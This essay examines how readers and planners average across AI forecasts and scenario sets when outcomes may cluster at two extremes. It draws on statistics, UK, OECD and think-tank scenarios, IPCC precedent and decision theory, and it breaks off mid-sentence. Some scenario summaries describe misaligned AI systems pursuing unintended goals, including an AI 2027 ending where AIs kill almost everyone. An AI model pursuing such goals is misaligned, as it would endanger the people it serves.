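# Averaging across extreme AI scenarios when outcomes may be bimodal

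## What do scenarios, forecasts and "bimodal" mean here?

Published accounts of where advanced AI may lead range from a plateau, in which the technology stalls and economies grow much as before, to a take-off, in which AI speeds up research and production many times over. The middle-ground heuristic is the assumption, made by many people who read both kinds of account, that the truth lies somewhere between them. It works well enough for many questions, but it can go badly wrong when outcomes cluster at two extremes or when a few rare extremes outweigh everything else. Malcolm Murray, research lead at SaferAI, which advises governments and AI companies on risk, complained in 2026 that AI forecasts between the extremes are disappearing. Some forecasts imply economic growth of about 2% a year and others about 15%, so an average of 8% matches neither group.

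Murray supports forecasting and proposes doing it on two levels. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* recounts that he qualified as a superforecaster, a title for the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament. His arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether AI outcomes fall into two clusters is a separate question. Judging it requires a few terms from planning and statistics.

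### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, usually without a probability attached. A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together to cover a range of futures. Herman Kahn developed the approach at the RAND Corporation while studying nuclear war, and Pierre Wack brought it into business at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* calls it "a disciplined method for imagining possible futures".

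*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a common, structured method for choosing scenarios. Workshop participants start with ten or more important and highly uncertain drivers of change and turn each into an axis between two opposite outcomes, "the extremes of the uncertainty". They then pick two independent axes, cross them, and write one scenario for each of the four quadrants. In a project on how Britain might reach net zero emissions, one axis ran from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other from low to high growth and technological progress.

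This method produces no scenario for the centre of the grid, so a gap in the middle of the resulting set is not evidence that middling futures are unlikely. GO-Science says explicitly that scenarios are not predictions.

A probability forecast is a numerical chance that someone assigns to a defined event, such as "a 20% chance that the US economy grows by more than 10% in some year before 2040". Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether the event happened. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts, so a single outcome reveals little about it. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which tosses will land heads.

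GO-Science contrasts futures thinking with forecasting. It argues that most forecasting models project past trends and assume the system will keep working the same way, so they become unreliable as the world changes. This is a fair criticism of trend models, but it applies less to probability forecasts in general, because a forecaster can estimate the probability that a trend will break.

In practice, scenarios and forecasts mix. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, narrates a rapid passage to AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought events would probably move more slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the probability lay on slower paths. That remark lets readers place the story within a range of outcomes,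 which they could not do from the story alone.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if a stated scenario comes true. The group behind *AI 2027* now publishes its dates in this form. The forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, so the dates don't account for the probability of such a slowdown.

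### Mean, median and mode

Someone who is unsure about a quantity can spread probability over its possible values. This gives a probability distribution, which can be graphed as a curve that is higher over more likely values. The mean is the average of all the values, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the quantity has an even chance of exceeding. The mode is the most likely value, where the curve is highest. All three are the same on a symmetrical bell curve, so people can usually say "the average" without specifying which one they mean.

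AI timelines show how the mode and median of a forecast can differ. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was after 2050. Ord argues that no single number sums up this distribution. Most listeners would take "four years" to mean between three and five, but Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on arrival within one year and another 10% on a wait of more than 25.

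Journalists have also confused the mode with the median. When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, and his median had already moved to 2028. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer median-based estimates and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) calls that comparison wrong but concedes that the group had not reported its medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but some of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

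Ord returned to the problem that summer in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which lists "consuming point estimates and discarding the error bars" among fourteen common mistakes. Error bars help with a curve like Kokotajlo's, but they help much less when the curve has two peaks.

### Two peaks and fat tails

A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks with less probability between them. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average. People confuse the two because both make the average a poor guide to a typical outcome, though for different reasons.

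Kokotajlo's curve has a single peak with a long tail to the right. It expresses great uncertainty without implying that AI will come either very soon or very late but not in between. Ord found that the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. So wide disagreement about dates is weak evidence for two peaks.

In a distribution with a fat tail, rare disasters can pull the mean far above most outcomes. Suppose the cost of an accident follows a lognormal curve, meaning that its logarithm follows an ordinary bell curve, with a median of $1 million and a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale. (The standard deviation measures spread; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) The cost curve has one peak, near $18,000, but its mean is about $7.4 million.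 About 84% of accidents cost less than the mean, and the costliest 1% account for 37% of the total cost. In a bimodal distribution, the mean can instead fall between two ordinary outcomes, in a range where outcomes rarely or never occur.

A distribution that combines two different groups does not always have two peaks. Textbooks long used human height as the standard example of a bimodal distribution, reasoning that men and women have different average heights. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked this against US survey data for people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. Combining the two bell curves in equal numbers produces a single peak.

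The reason is a rule that goes back at least to 1904. An equal mixture of two normal curves (bell curves) with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ has two peaks if and only if

|μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ.

The proof uses only the shape of the normal curve, which bends downward like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean and upward like the side of a bowl further out. If the two means are less than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them lies in the dome of both curves. The sum of two domes is a dome, so the mixture has its only peak there. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the halfway point lies in the bowl of both curves, so the mixture dips there and rises to a peak on either side.

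Two peaks are harder to get when the weights are unequal. Schilling and colleagues calculate that with a 70–30 split and equal standard deviations, the means must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to produce two peaks. The dip between the peaks is shallow when they first appear. Even with equal weights, the means must be about three standard deviations apart before the curve's midpoint is 36% lower than its peaks.

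They also looked into why photographs of students lined up by height often show two peaks. Some students seem to have rounded their height up to six feet, and small groups are lumpy by chance. A 1914 photograph of 175 students looks bimodal although all of them were men. A small sample can therefore show two peaks when there is only one group, and a mixture of two groups can also show just one peak. With a few dozen AI forecasts, it is easy to misjudge the number of groups in either direction.

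### The two-world example

Suppose, using Murray's numbers, that the economy ends up in either a normal world, where growth centres on 2% a year, or a transformative world, where it centres on 15%. Suppose also that growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point in each world. The peaks are then 13 standard deviations apart, far more than the two that the rule requires.

At equal weights the mean is 8.5%. The chance that growth lands within one percentage point of that figure is about one in 50 million, and the chance that it lands between 5% and 12% is only about one in 740. Reporting the mixture's standard deviation of 6.6 points alongside the mean would still mislead readers who picture a single bell curve, because that curve puts about 40% of the probability between 5% and 12%.

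The median might seem the safer summary, since extreme values do not drag it about. Here it behaves worse than the mean:

| Chance of the transformative world | Mean growth | Median growth | Most likely growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 2% |
| 30% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 2% |
| 45% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 2% and 15% tie |
| 55% | 9.2% | 13.7% | 15% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 15% |
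| 90% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 15% |

As the chance of the transformative world rises from 45% to 55%, the mean rises by 1.3 points and the median by more than ten. Half the probability must lie on each side of the median, and almost none lies in the gap between the two clusters, so the median jumps across the gap when the majority of the probability moves from one cluster to the other. Two forecasters with nearly the same view can therefore report medians that suggest a deep disagreement. But when the chance of the transformative world triples from 10% to 30%, the median barely changes.

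How empty the middle is depends on the one-point standard deviation, which is surely too small for an economy that nobody has ever seen. The distribution would still have two peaks with considerably larger standard deviations. If they were 2 points in the normal world and 4 in the transformative one, the factors that Schilling and colleagues give imply that, at equal weights, the two means would have to be about 6.5 points apart for the distribution to be bimodal, which is half the gap in the example. But the band from 5% to 12% would then hold about 14% of the probability. A distribution can be bimodal and still give the middle a fair chance, so the depth of the dip matters as much as whether there is one.

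People may also find it hard to notice when a distribution has two peaks. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Calculate or wait*, point out that the mean is a good guess at the next value from a single-peaked distribution but obviously a bad one when there are two peaks. In their account, people often judge a distribution's shape from the few cases they can hold in mind at once, perhaps two to six. Samples that small tend to create an "illusion of unimodality", in which the distribution seems to have one peak whatever its true shape. Their experiments used numbers that people had encountered in a laboratory, so applying the result to AI forecasts is a guess, though it has some basis, since few readers have more than a handful of scenarios in mind.

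### Outcomes, forecasts and policies

Talk of splitting the difference between AI scenarios blurs three operations. Someone may average outcomes, or people's forecasts, or policies.

Anyone who wants "the average scenario" has to say which quantity is being averaged, because the answer depends on it. Averaging growth rates of 2% and 15% a year gives 8.5%, and an economy growing steadily at that rate becomes 5.1 times as large over twenty years. Over the same period, an economy growing at 2% becomes 1.5 times as large and one growing at 15% becomes 16 times as large, so the average of the two final sizes is about 8.9 times the starting size.

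Combining several people's forecasts into one is called pooling, and it can preserve the separate peaks. Suppose one forecaster gives the transformative world a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. The average of their probabilities is 50%, which still describes two distinct worlds. But if each forecaster first reduces the forecast to a mean growth rate, 3.3% for one and 13.7% for the other, the average is 8.5%, which no longer distinguishes the two worlds. Murray's complaint therefore applies fully to pooled growth rates but hardly at all to pooled probabilities.

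Averaging policies raises yet another issue, because a planner chooses a policy. A finance ministry could borrow as if growth will be 2%, borrow as if it will be 15%, or borrow an amount in between. Whether the in-between amount is a good choice depends on what it would cost at each growth rate. The ministry may have good reason to choose it even when it is sure that growth will not be 8.5%, the midpoint.

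## How are sets of scenarios read, and do readers settle on the middle?

Officials who have to plan for AI, such as those in a finance ministry deciding how much to borrow, often work from a set of scenarios that has no probabilities attached. Their conclusions depend on which scenarios were included and on whether they read the instructions for using them. Three sets on advanced AI are in circulation in Europe, from the British government, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and a think tank. None of them gives probabilities for its scenarios.

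### What the sets contain

The newest set is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It describes five versions of 2030, grouped by how fast AI has advanced. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. This leads either to Slow Burn, with little disruption, or to Open Frontier, in which many people lose their jobs and security measures struggle to contain the harm. If progress continues on its present trend, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and humans are still involved in most of the work. In Transformation Economy, employers replace people with AI, and the profits largely go abroad. In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend) pose severe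 risks.

The office wants officials to test policies against these futures. It says that the scenarios are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that "the future may involve elements from all scenarios". The office is more definite in the main text, where it says that the real future *will* include elements of each or pass from one into another.

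Telling readers that reality will contain a bit of everything invites them to combine scenarios, which is different from averaging them. Britain could end up with the freely available models of Open Frontier and the job market of Augmented Growth, without being in the middle on either. But some features exclude each other. AI progress cannot have both slowed and taken off by 2030, unless it did one and then the other. A reader who expects a bit of everything and needs a single figure for AI capability may well pick one from the middle of the range.

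Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios lie along a single line, so readers can easily see where the middle is. In the first, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours, though unreliably. In the second, it handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days, and in the third, many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, it equals or surpasses humans at cognitive work in general.

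Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great. But they report that when they asked experts what level of performance to expect by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. Their interviewees included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, so a reader who settled on the middle of this set would have some support from prominent experts.

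The support is weaker than it looks. All the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included superintelligence, and they had little confidence in their predictions. Asking people what level they expect also encourages a single answer, so an expert who thought AI would either stall or accelerate, with almost no chance of anything in between, would have had trouble answering.

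The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. Plateau, for example, ends either in a "bright winter" of modest, cheap and useful AI or in "decentralised mayhem", where criminals run powerful models that anyone can download. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether a single dominant actor controls the most advanced AI or several compete. In its methodology, the Centre explains that its staff considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it. They wanted policymakers to consider each possibility, and the decisions leading to it, without first asking which was most probable.

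Claims about likelihood still appear in scenario reports. One of the Centre's key takeaways is that non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely. The Government Office for Science reports that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures", which can only mean most of the futures its staff wrote. Such a count would be evidence about the world if the scenarios were a fair sample of what could happen, but the office did not select them to be one.

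### Who decides where the middle is

The Government Office for Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), shows how the choice of scenarios moves the centre. It dates from 2023, although the government published it later. The team gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones to reach a shortlist of 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

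The authors also "deliberately avoided including any scenarios that are largely benign or favourable", though they insisted that a better future was possible. Departments were going to test policies against the set, so the authors assumed no new British policy and wanted every scenario to pose a problem.

They scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties. The last column of the table is an addition, and gives what a reader would get by averaging:

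| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | *Average* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |

Global cooperation averages 1.8, and no scenario scores above 3. Someone who took the middle of this set as a best guess would expect governments to cooperate badly, but would have learned only that the scenarios were chosen to be difficult. Adding one benign scenario with a score of 5 would raise the average to 2.3, even though nothing in the world had changed.

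Every scenario scores either 1 or 5 for access to AI, so the average of 2.6 describes none of them. No scenario falls in between because the set started from extremes, and actual access in 2030 could easily turn out to be a 3.

The office also commissioned research on how members of the public saw the five scenarios. Participants found the risks easy to imagine and the opportunities harder to grasp. This may reflect how people think, but it may also be because the favourable futures had been removed from the set they were shown.

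The Centre for Future Generations made similar choices with more factors. Its staff reduced 25 candidates to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. The last criterion could rule out a combination regardless of its probability. For example, they dropped the possibility that powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say this was "not because it is unlikely" but because cases of misuse matter more to policymakers.

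The five scenarios have no middle on yes-or-no factors, but on some other measures one scenario falls between others. For example, the computing power used for the largest training runs grows at a base rate of 2.5 times a year in Plateau, 3 times in Big AI and 3.5 times in Take-off, before the Centre allows for a gradual slowdown.

The middle of a set of scenarios also depends on when the set was written. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, so in their lowest scenario AI stays at about the level of that autumn until 2030. The Government Office for Science, writing eight months later, cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, of the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time. By METR's measure, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Because AI has continued to improve, the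 bottom of the OECD range is already below current capabilities, and the middle is lower than it would be in a set written today.

### The climate scenarios that were supposed to have no centre

Climate researchers have had longer to learn how people use sets of scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. Each of the four scenario families (A1, A2, B1 and B2) is based on a different story about how the world develops.

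The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* explicitly states that there is no "central" or "best-guess" scenario and that none of the 40 should be treated as a mean or median. A scenario's position within the range does not indicate how likely it is. The report also tells users not to mix components from different scenarios, such as population from one and economic development from another.

That last rule is nearly the opposite of the British advice that the real future will draw on every scenario, probably because the two sets have different uses. Climate modellers feed emissions scenarios into their calculations, and population assumptions that don't fit the economic ones produce meaningless results. A civil servant in a workshop can combine ideas from different stories without harm.

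Readers still looked for a centre. In 2003, during a public dispute over the scenarios' economic assumptions, an Australian blogger who had been working through them concluded that reality would very likely fall somewhere in between. Another blogger replied that all the scenarios exaggerated emissions, which would make the middle too high as well.

"Somewhere in between" can mean that reality will lie inside the range, which is fairly safe to assume when the range is this wide. The IPCC had excluded only outlying "surprise" and "disaster" cases from the published literature. The phrase can also mean that reality will lie near the centre of the range, and readers can easily slip from the first meaning to this one. The second claim is much stronger, and the scenarios don't support it.

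Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, found that even people who had worked on the scenarios disagreed about how to read them. Officially, the four scenario families were equally possible. Yet some of the scenarios' authors, writing elsewhere, treated B2 as "dynamics-as-usual", or roughly the default, and B2's emissions lie between the extremes. A popular book on climate change instead took A1FI, a scenario with very high emissions, as business as usual.

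So readers do not always settle on the middle. These readers all wanted a scenario to treat as the default, and governments seem to want one too. Schenk and Lensink report that when the OECD was preparing a new environmental outlook, policymakers from every member country except the Netherlands wanted a single reference scenario instead of several. Their source is a personal communication, so the report is hearsay, though plausible.

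Schenk and Lensink blame the lack of information about likelihood, and call a scenario set without any such assessment "a toothless tiger". Readers who got no guidance judged likelihood for themselves, and it was hard to accept that the scenarios were "equally possible". In several of them, income per head in some regions grew by more than 3% a year for a century. In the historical figures that Schenk and Lensink cite, growth had never exceeded that rate over even half a century.

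### How *AI 2027* became a forecast

A single scenario has no middle for readers to settle on. They can believe it, reject it, or put it at one end of a range of their own. Parts of the press took *AI 2027* for a prediction.

In the story, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. Automated research then takes AI from coding to superintelligence in about a year. When signs of misalignment appear, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race goes on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, and its AIs turn out to share human aims.

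In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked the co-author Eli Lifland why a forecast should have two endings. Lifland replied that one reason was a worry that people would think the authors were more confident than they were if there was only one ending.

The second ending didn't prevent that. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* calls the work a scenario, but then reports that Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline" because progress will be slower than "he initially predicted". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that coverage like this confused the mode with the median. It also objected that some papers implied the authors had been sure of 2027, and that several attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's assumptions, which the group's forecasting website used by default. The site labeled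 the assumptions as Lifland's, but the group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. His median didn't move until February 2025, two months before publication, when it became 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten at the launch that the story kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland told Filan much the same, adding that basically the whole team saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year.

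When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Anyone who took the title to mean an even chance by 2027 therefore had an earlier median than either of them.

The newspapers had some excuse, because the authors published numerical forecasts beside the story. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as timing and whether the AIs would be misaligned, but for the details they chose specifics they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

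Lifland also warned that a story that follows the most likely outcome at every step can contain too few extraordinary events. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so the story would contain no such events. But if the months are independent, the chance of going three years without one is only about a third. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few extraordinary events, which is a second reason, besides the date, for not reading a most-likely story as a typical future.

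### Sets of three

People who run scenario exercises have long worried that readers will settle on the middle one. Peter Schwartz, who headed scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1980s, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against ending up with three scenarios, because readers new to the method tend to pick the middle one as the most likely and treat it as a forecast.

The current AI sets technically follow this advice, with four or five scenarios each. But the Government Office for Science groups its five into three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. It has in effect published a set of three on the pace of AI progress, where forecasters disagree most sharply.

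Using an even number of scenarios doesn't stop readers from settling on the middle if the scenarios are ordered along a single scale. The OECD paper has no single middle scenario, but it has two intermediate ones, and the experts' expectations matched those. A two-by-two grid works better because its four scenarios have no natural order. But a reader who cares about only one of the two axes still sees a high end and a low end, and is tempted to choose a point halfway between them.

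Schenk and Lensink would rather improve the labels on scenarios. They suggest that the IPCC's critics might have had less to attack if the panel had called B1 "extremely optimistic" about economic growth in poorer countries. They prefer words to numerical probabilities because, they argue, a probability distribution draws the audience's attention to dynamics-as-usual. That is a fair worry about a bell curve, but a curve with two peaks would draw attention to the peaks.

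All of this comes from practical experience. Schwartz had watched many managers read scenarios, which is some evidence, but watching them is not the same as comparing people who received three scenarios with similar people who received four.

### Experiments on conflicting forecasts

Psychologists have tested something close to the middle-ground heuristic with forecasts of sea-level rise. They had 130 students at two New York universities read about Southern California ports that might need raising, along with projections from pairs of experts for the next 50 years. When one expert forecast 10 inches and the other 40, the students' best guesses averaged 25.1 inches, almost exactly halfway.

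Most students guessed something between the two experts' figures. If half had sided with each expert, the average would still have been 25 inches, but the standard deviation would have been 15. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 5 inches, so at most about one student in ten can have sided outright with either expert.

However, the payment rule rewarded students for guessing near the middle. Each student bet $10 on their guess, doubling the money if it came within 10% of the "true" figure and losing it otherwise. The experimenters generated that figure by averaging ten draws from a bell curve spread over the experts' range, so it would usually land near 25 and almost never near 10 or 40. A student who worked this out would have answered 25 whatever they believed about the sea. A student who hadn't, and who thought one expert was right and the other wrong, should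 have bet on one expert's figure, because 25 would lose whichever expert was right. Few did, so most students either thought the middle was likely or guessed what the experimenters would count as true.

After seeing one expert forecast 10 inches and the other 40, the students gave an average likely range of 13.6 to 35.4 inches, which excludes both forecasts. When both experts instead gave the same vague forecast of 10 to 40 inches, the students' average best guess was nearly the same, at 25.9 inches, but they were more confident in it and gave a slightly wider range. Conflict between the experts therefore lowered the students' confidence in a middle value but didn't move them away from it.

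In a follow-up, 937 adults, most of them from an online panel, saw the same forecasts of 10 and 40 inches and guessed about 21 on average, 3.7 inches below the midpoint. They may have distrusted the alarming forecast more than the mild one. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, they will settle between the normal and the transformative world, but nearer the normal one. That is a guess, since people distrust forecasts of rising seas and of economic growth for different reasons.

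The follow-up also included pairs of ranges, some of which had a gap between them. Guesses moved further from the average of the forecasts when there was a gap than when one range lay inside the other. People may therefore notice when neither range covers the middle, but the difference was only 1.8 inches and barely reached statistical significance.

In the first study, the psychologists varied whether the two experts had used the same climate model and whether they had started from the same conditions. Neither made a detectable difference to the students' answers. The students paid attention to the numbers and ignored how the experts had arrived at them. Readers of scenario sets may likewise ignore statements that scenarios are not predictions, although nobody in this experiment saw such a disclaimer.

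The students had good reason to choose the middle. Sea level is a continuous quantity, and two competent forecasters can easily err on opposite sides of the true value, so the halfway point is a sensible guess. The experiment shows that people choose the middle in a case like this, but it doesn't show whether they would still choose it where the middle is unreasonable.

Teigen and colleagues (2022) studied what people mean by "likely" in six studies with 2,228 participants. People called central segments of a distribution "likely" even when those segments were improbable. Readers may plausibly give a middle scenario too much credit for the same reason. But none of the studies used a bimodal distribution. When a distribution has a single peak, outcomes near the centre are usually among the more probable ones, so favouring them is more imprecise than seriously wrong.

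Work by Lindskog and colleagues on small samples suggests that people should be better at recognising a distribution with few outcomes in the middle when they have many examples, or a picture of the whole curve, than when they have only a handful. Readers of AI scenarios have four or five examples that somebody selected for contrast, and they won't learn for years which scenario came closest to what happened.

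These experiments leave the main question open, because none of them used scenarios or asked about AI. A direct test would not be hard to design. One group would read a plateau scenario and a take-off scenario, and a second group would read the same two plus a middling one. Everyone would then divide 100 points among possible growth rates, which would let people express a belief in two clusters. If the first group still put most of its points near 8%, readers would be using the middle-ground heuristic even without a middle scenario. If the first group left the centre nearly empty and the second filled it, Schwartz would have been right about sets of three. Half of each group should also get a prominent warning that the scenarios are not predictions, because scenario writers rely heavily on that warning and these experiments never tested whether it works.

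## When does acting on the average go wrong, and when is it right?

A finance ministry might expect growth of either 2% or 15%. Whether it should borrow as if growth will be 8.5% depends on how the cost of a mistake rises with its size. The number of peaks in the distribution matters much less than one might expect.

### Which single number is best?

Suppose the ministry has to plan for one growth figure, the two worlds are equally likely, and the spread within each is small enough to ignore. Suppose also that the penalty for being wrong is the square of the error, so an error of two points is four times as bad as an error of one. Planning for 8.5% guarantees an error of 6.5 points and a penalty of 42.25. Planning for 2% brings no penalty in the normal world and a penalty of 169 in the transformative one, for an average of 84.5. Planning for 8.5% therefore has half the expected penalty, even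 though it is certain to be wrong and 2% has an even chance of being right.

This holds for any distribution with a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation). If growth Y has mean μ and variance σ², the expected cost of planning for x is

E[(x − Y)²] = σ² + (x − μ)².

The planner's choice doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero when x equals the mean. The formula doesn't depend on how many peaks the distribution has.

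The best number to plan for depends on how errors are penalised. If the penalty equals the size of the error, the best choice is the median. With a 30% chance of the transformative world, planning for the mean of 5.9% gives an average error of about 5.5 points, while planning for the median of 2% gives 3.9. If all that matters is being within a point of the true value, the best choice is the mode, and 8.5% is close to the worst.

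Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, treats these as cases of one procedure. The decision maker assigns a loss to every combination of action and outcome, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Gneiting also shows that when nobody specifies the loss, which forecaster looks best can depend on the error measure. In a simulation of 100,000 daily asset prices, a "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, the pessimist had the lowest absolute error by a small margin, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast.

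Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a named statistic such as the mean. Asking an economist for "a growth forecast under AI" does neither. In the two-world example, an economist who gives the transformative world a 45% chance could honestly answer 7.9%, 3.3% or 2%, depending on which statistic they reported.

### When a planner needs only the mean

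In the 1950s Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, developed a planning method based on the advantage of the mean. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces the method to military-funded research and a paint factory in Pittsburgh. Each month the factory's manager had to choose production and inventory levels without knowing future sales. Using the full probability distribution of sales would have taken more data and computing power than the factory had.

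Simon and his colleagues avoided this problem by approximating the factory's costs with a quadratic function, which contains squares and products of the variables but no higher powers. The approximation fit reasonably well, since too much stock cost money to store and too little led to back orders and delayed shipments. Simon then proved that the manager could replace uncertain future sales with their expected values and still make the best decision, a property called certainty equivalence.

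The one-period case takes three lines. Let the cost of action *a* when the outcome is *y* be

pa² + qay + ry², with p > 0.

The expected cost is then

pa² + qaE[y] + rE[y²].

Only the last term depends on how spread out *y* is, and it does not contain *a*. The best action is therefore −qE[y]/2p, whether *y* has one peak or two.

The method seems to have suited the factory. The team compared six years of actual decisions with those the rule would have produced, and concluded that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Even if the team had estimated costs at double or half their true level, the factory's costs would have been only 11% higher than with correct estimates.

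Simon's theorem covers a series of decisions, and the economist Henri Theil later generalised it. In the version in Theil (1957), *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, the best first-period action is, under certain conditions, the one a planner would take after replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. This result applies only to the first period. In Theil's contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the planner solves the problem again a year later with updated means. So a ministry with quadratic costs could borrow this year as if growth will be 8.5% and change course once it learns which world it is in, but the theorem doesn't justify following an 8.5% path for a decade.

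Uncertainty still makes the planner worse off in these problems, but choosing differently would not help. In a small example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, the standard deviation of the random shocks rises from 0 to 3. The expected loss keeps rising with it, while the best decision rule stays exactly the same.

Besides quadratic costs, certainty equivalence requires that the equations linking actions to results are linear and that the planner knows how strong the effect of an action is. William Brainard argued in 1967 that a central bank unsure of its own power should respond more cautiously than the certainty-equivalent policy (Federal Reserve, 2024). Suppose a policy is equally likely to have half its expected effect or one and a half times that effect. If the planner minimises the expected squared error, the best policy is 80% as strong as the one they would choose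 if the average effect were certain. This may matter for AI policy because a retraining programme, for example, could work quite differently in the normal and transformative worlds.

Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* finds that a planner who wants a decision rule that is robust to errors in the model can still optimise first as if the future were known. Doubts about the model change only the forecasts that the planner then uses.

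A more serious objection concerns how losses are modelled. In *Monetary Policy Flexibility, Risk Management, and Financial Disruptions* (2008), a speech given early in the financial crisis, Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that a central bank using the standard linear-quadratic model would ignore the variance of shocks and every other feature of their distribution except the mean. He thought this reasonable in normal times but inadequate in a crisis, because credit can dry up suddenly and most people care more about avoiding the worst cases than a quadratic function implies. A central bank might therefore cut interest rates further than the most likely outcome would justify, as insurance. Both reasons plausibly apply to advanced AI, where changes could be abrupt and some losses irreversible.

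### Growth compounds, so averages of growth mislead

After ten years, an economy growing at 2% a year is 1.22 times its starting size, and one growing at 15% is 4.05 times. If the two are equally likely, the average outcome is 2.63 times the starting size. But an economy growing at the average rate, 8.5% a year, reaches only 2.26 times.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function f, one whose graph curves upward,

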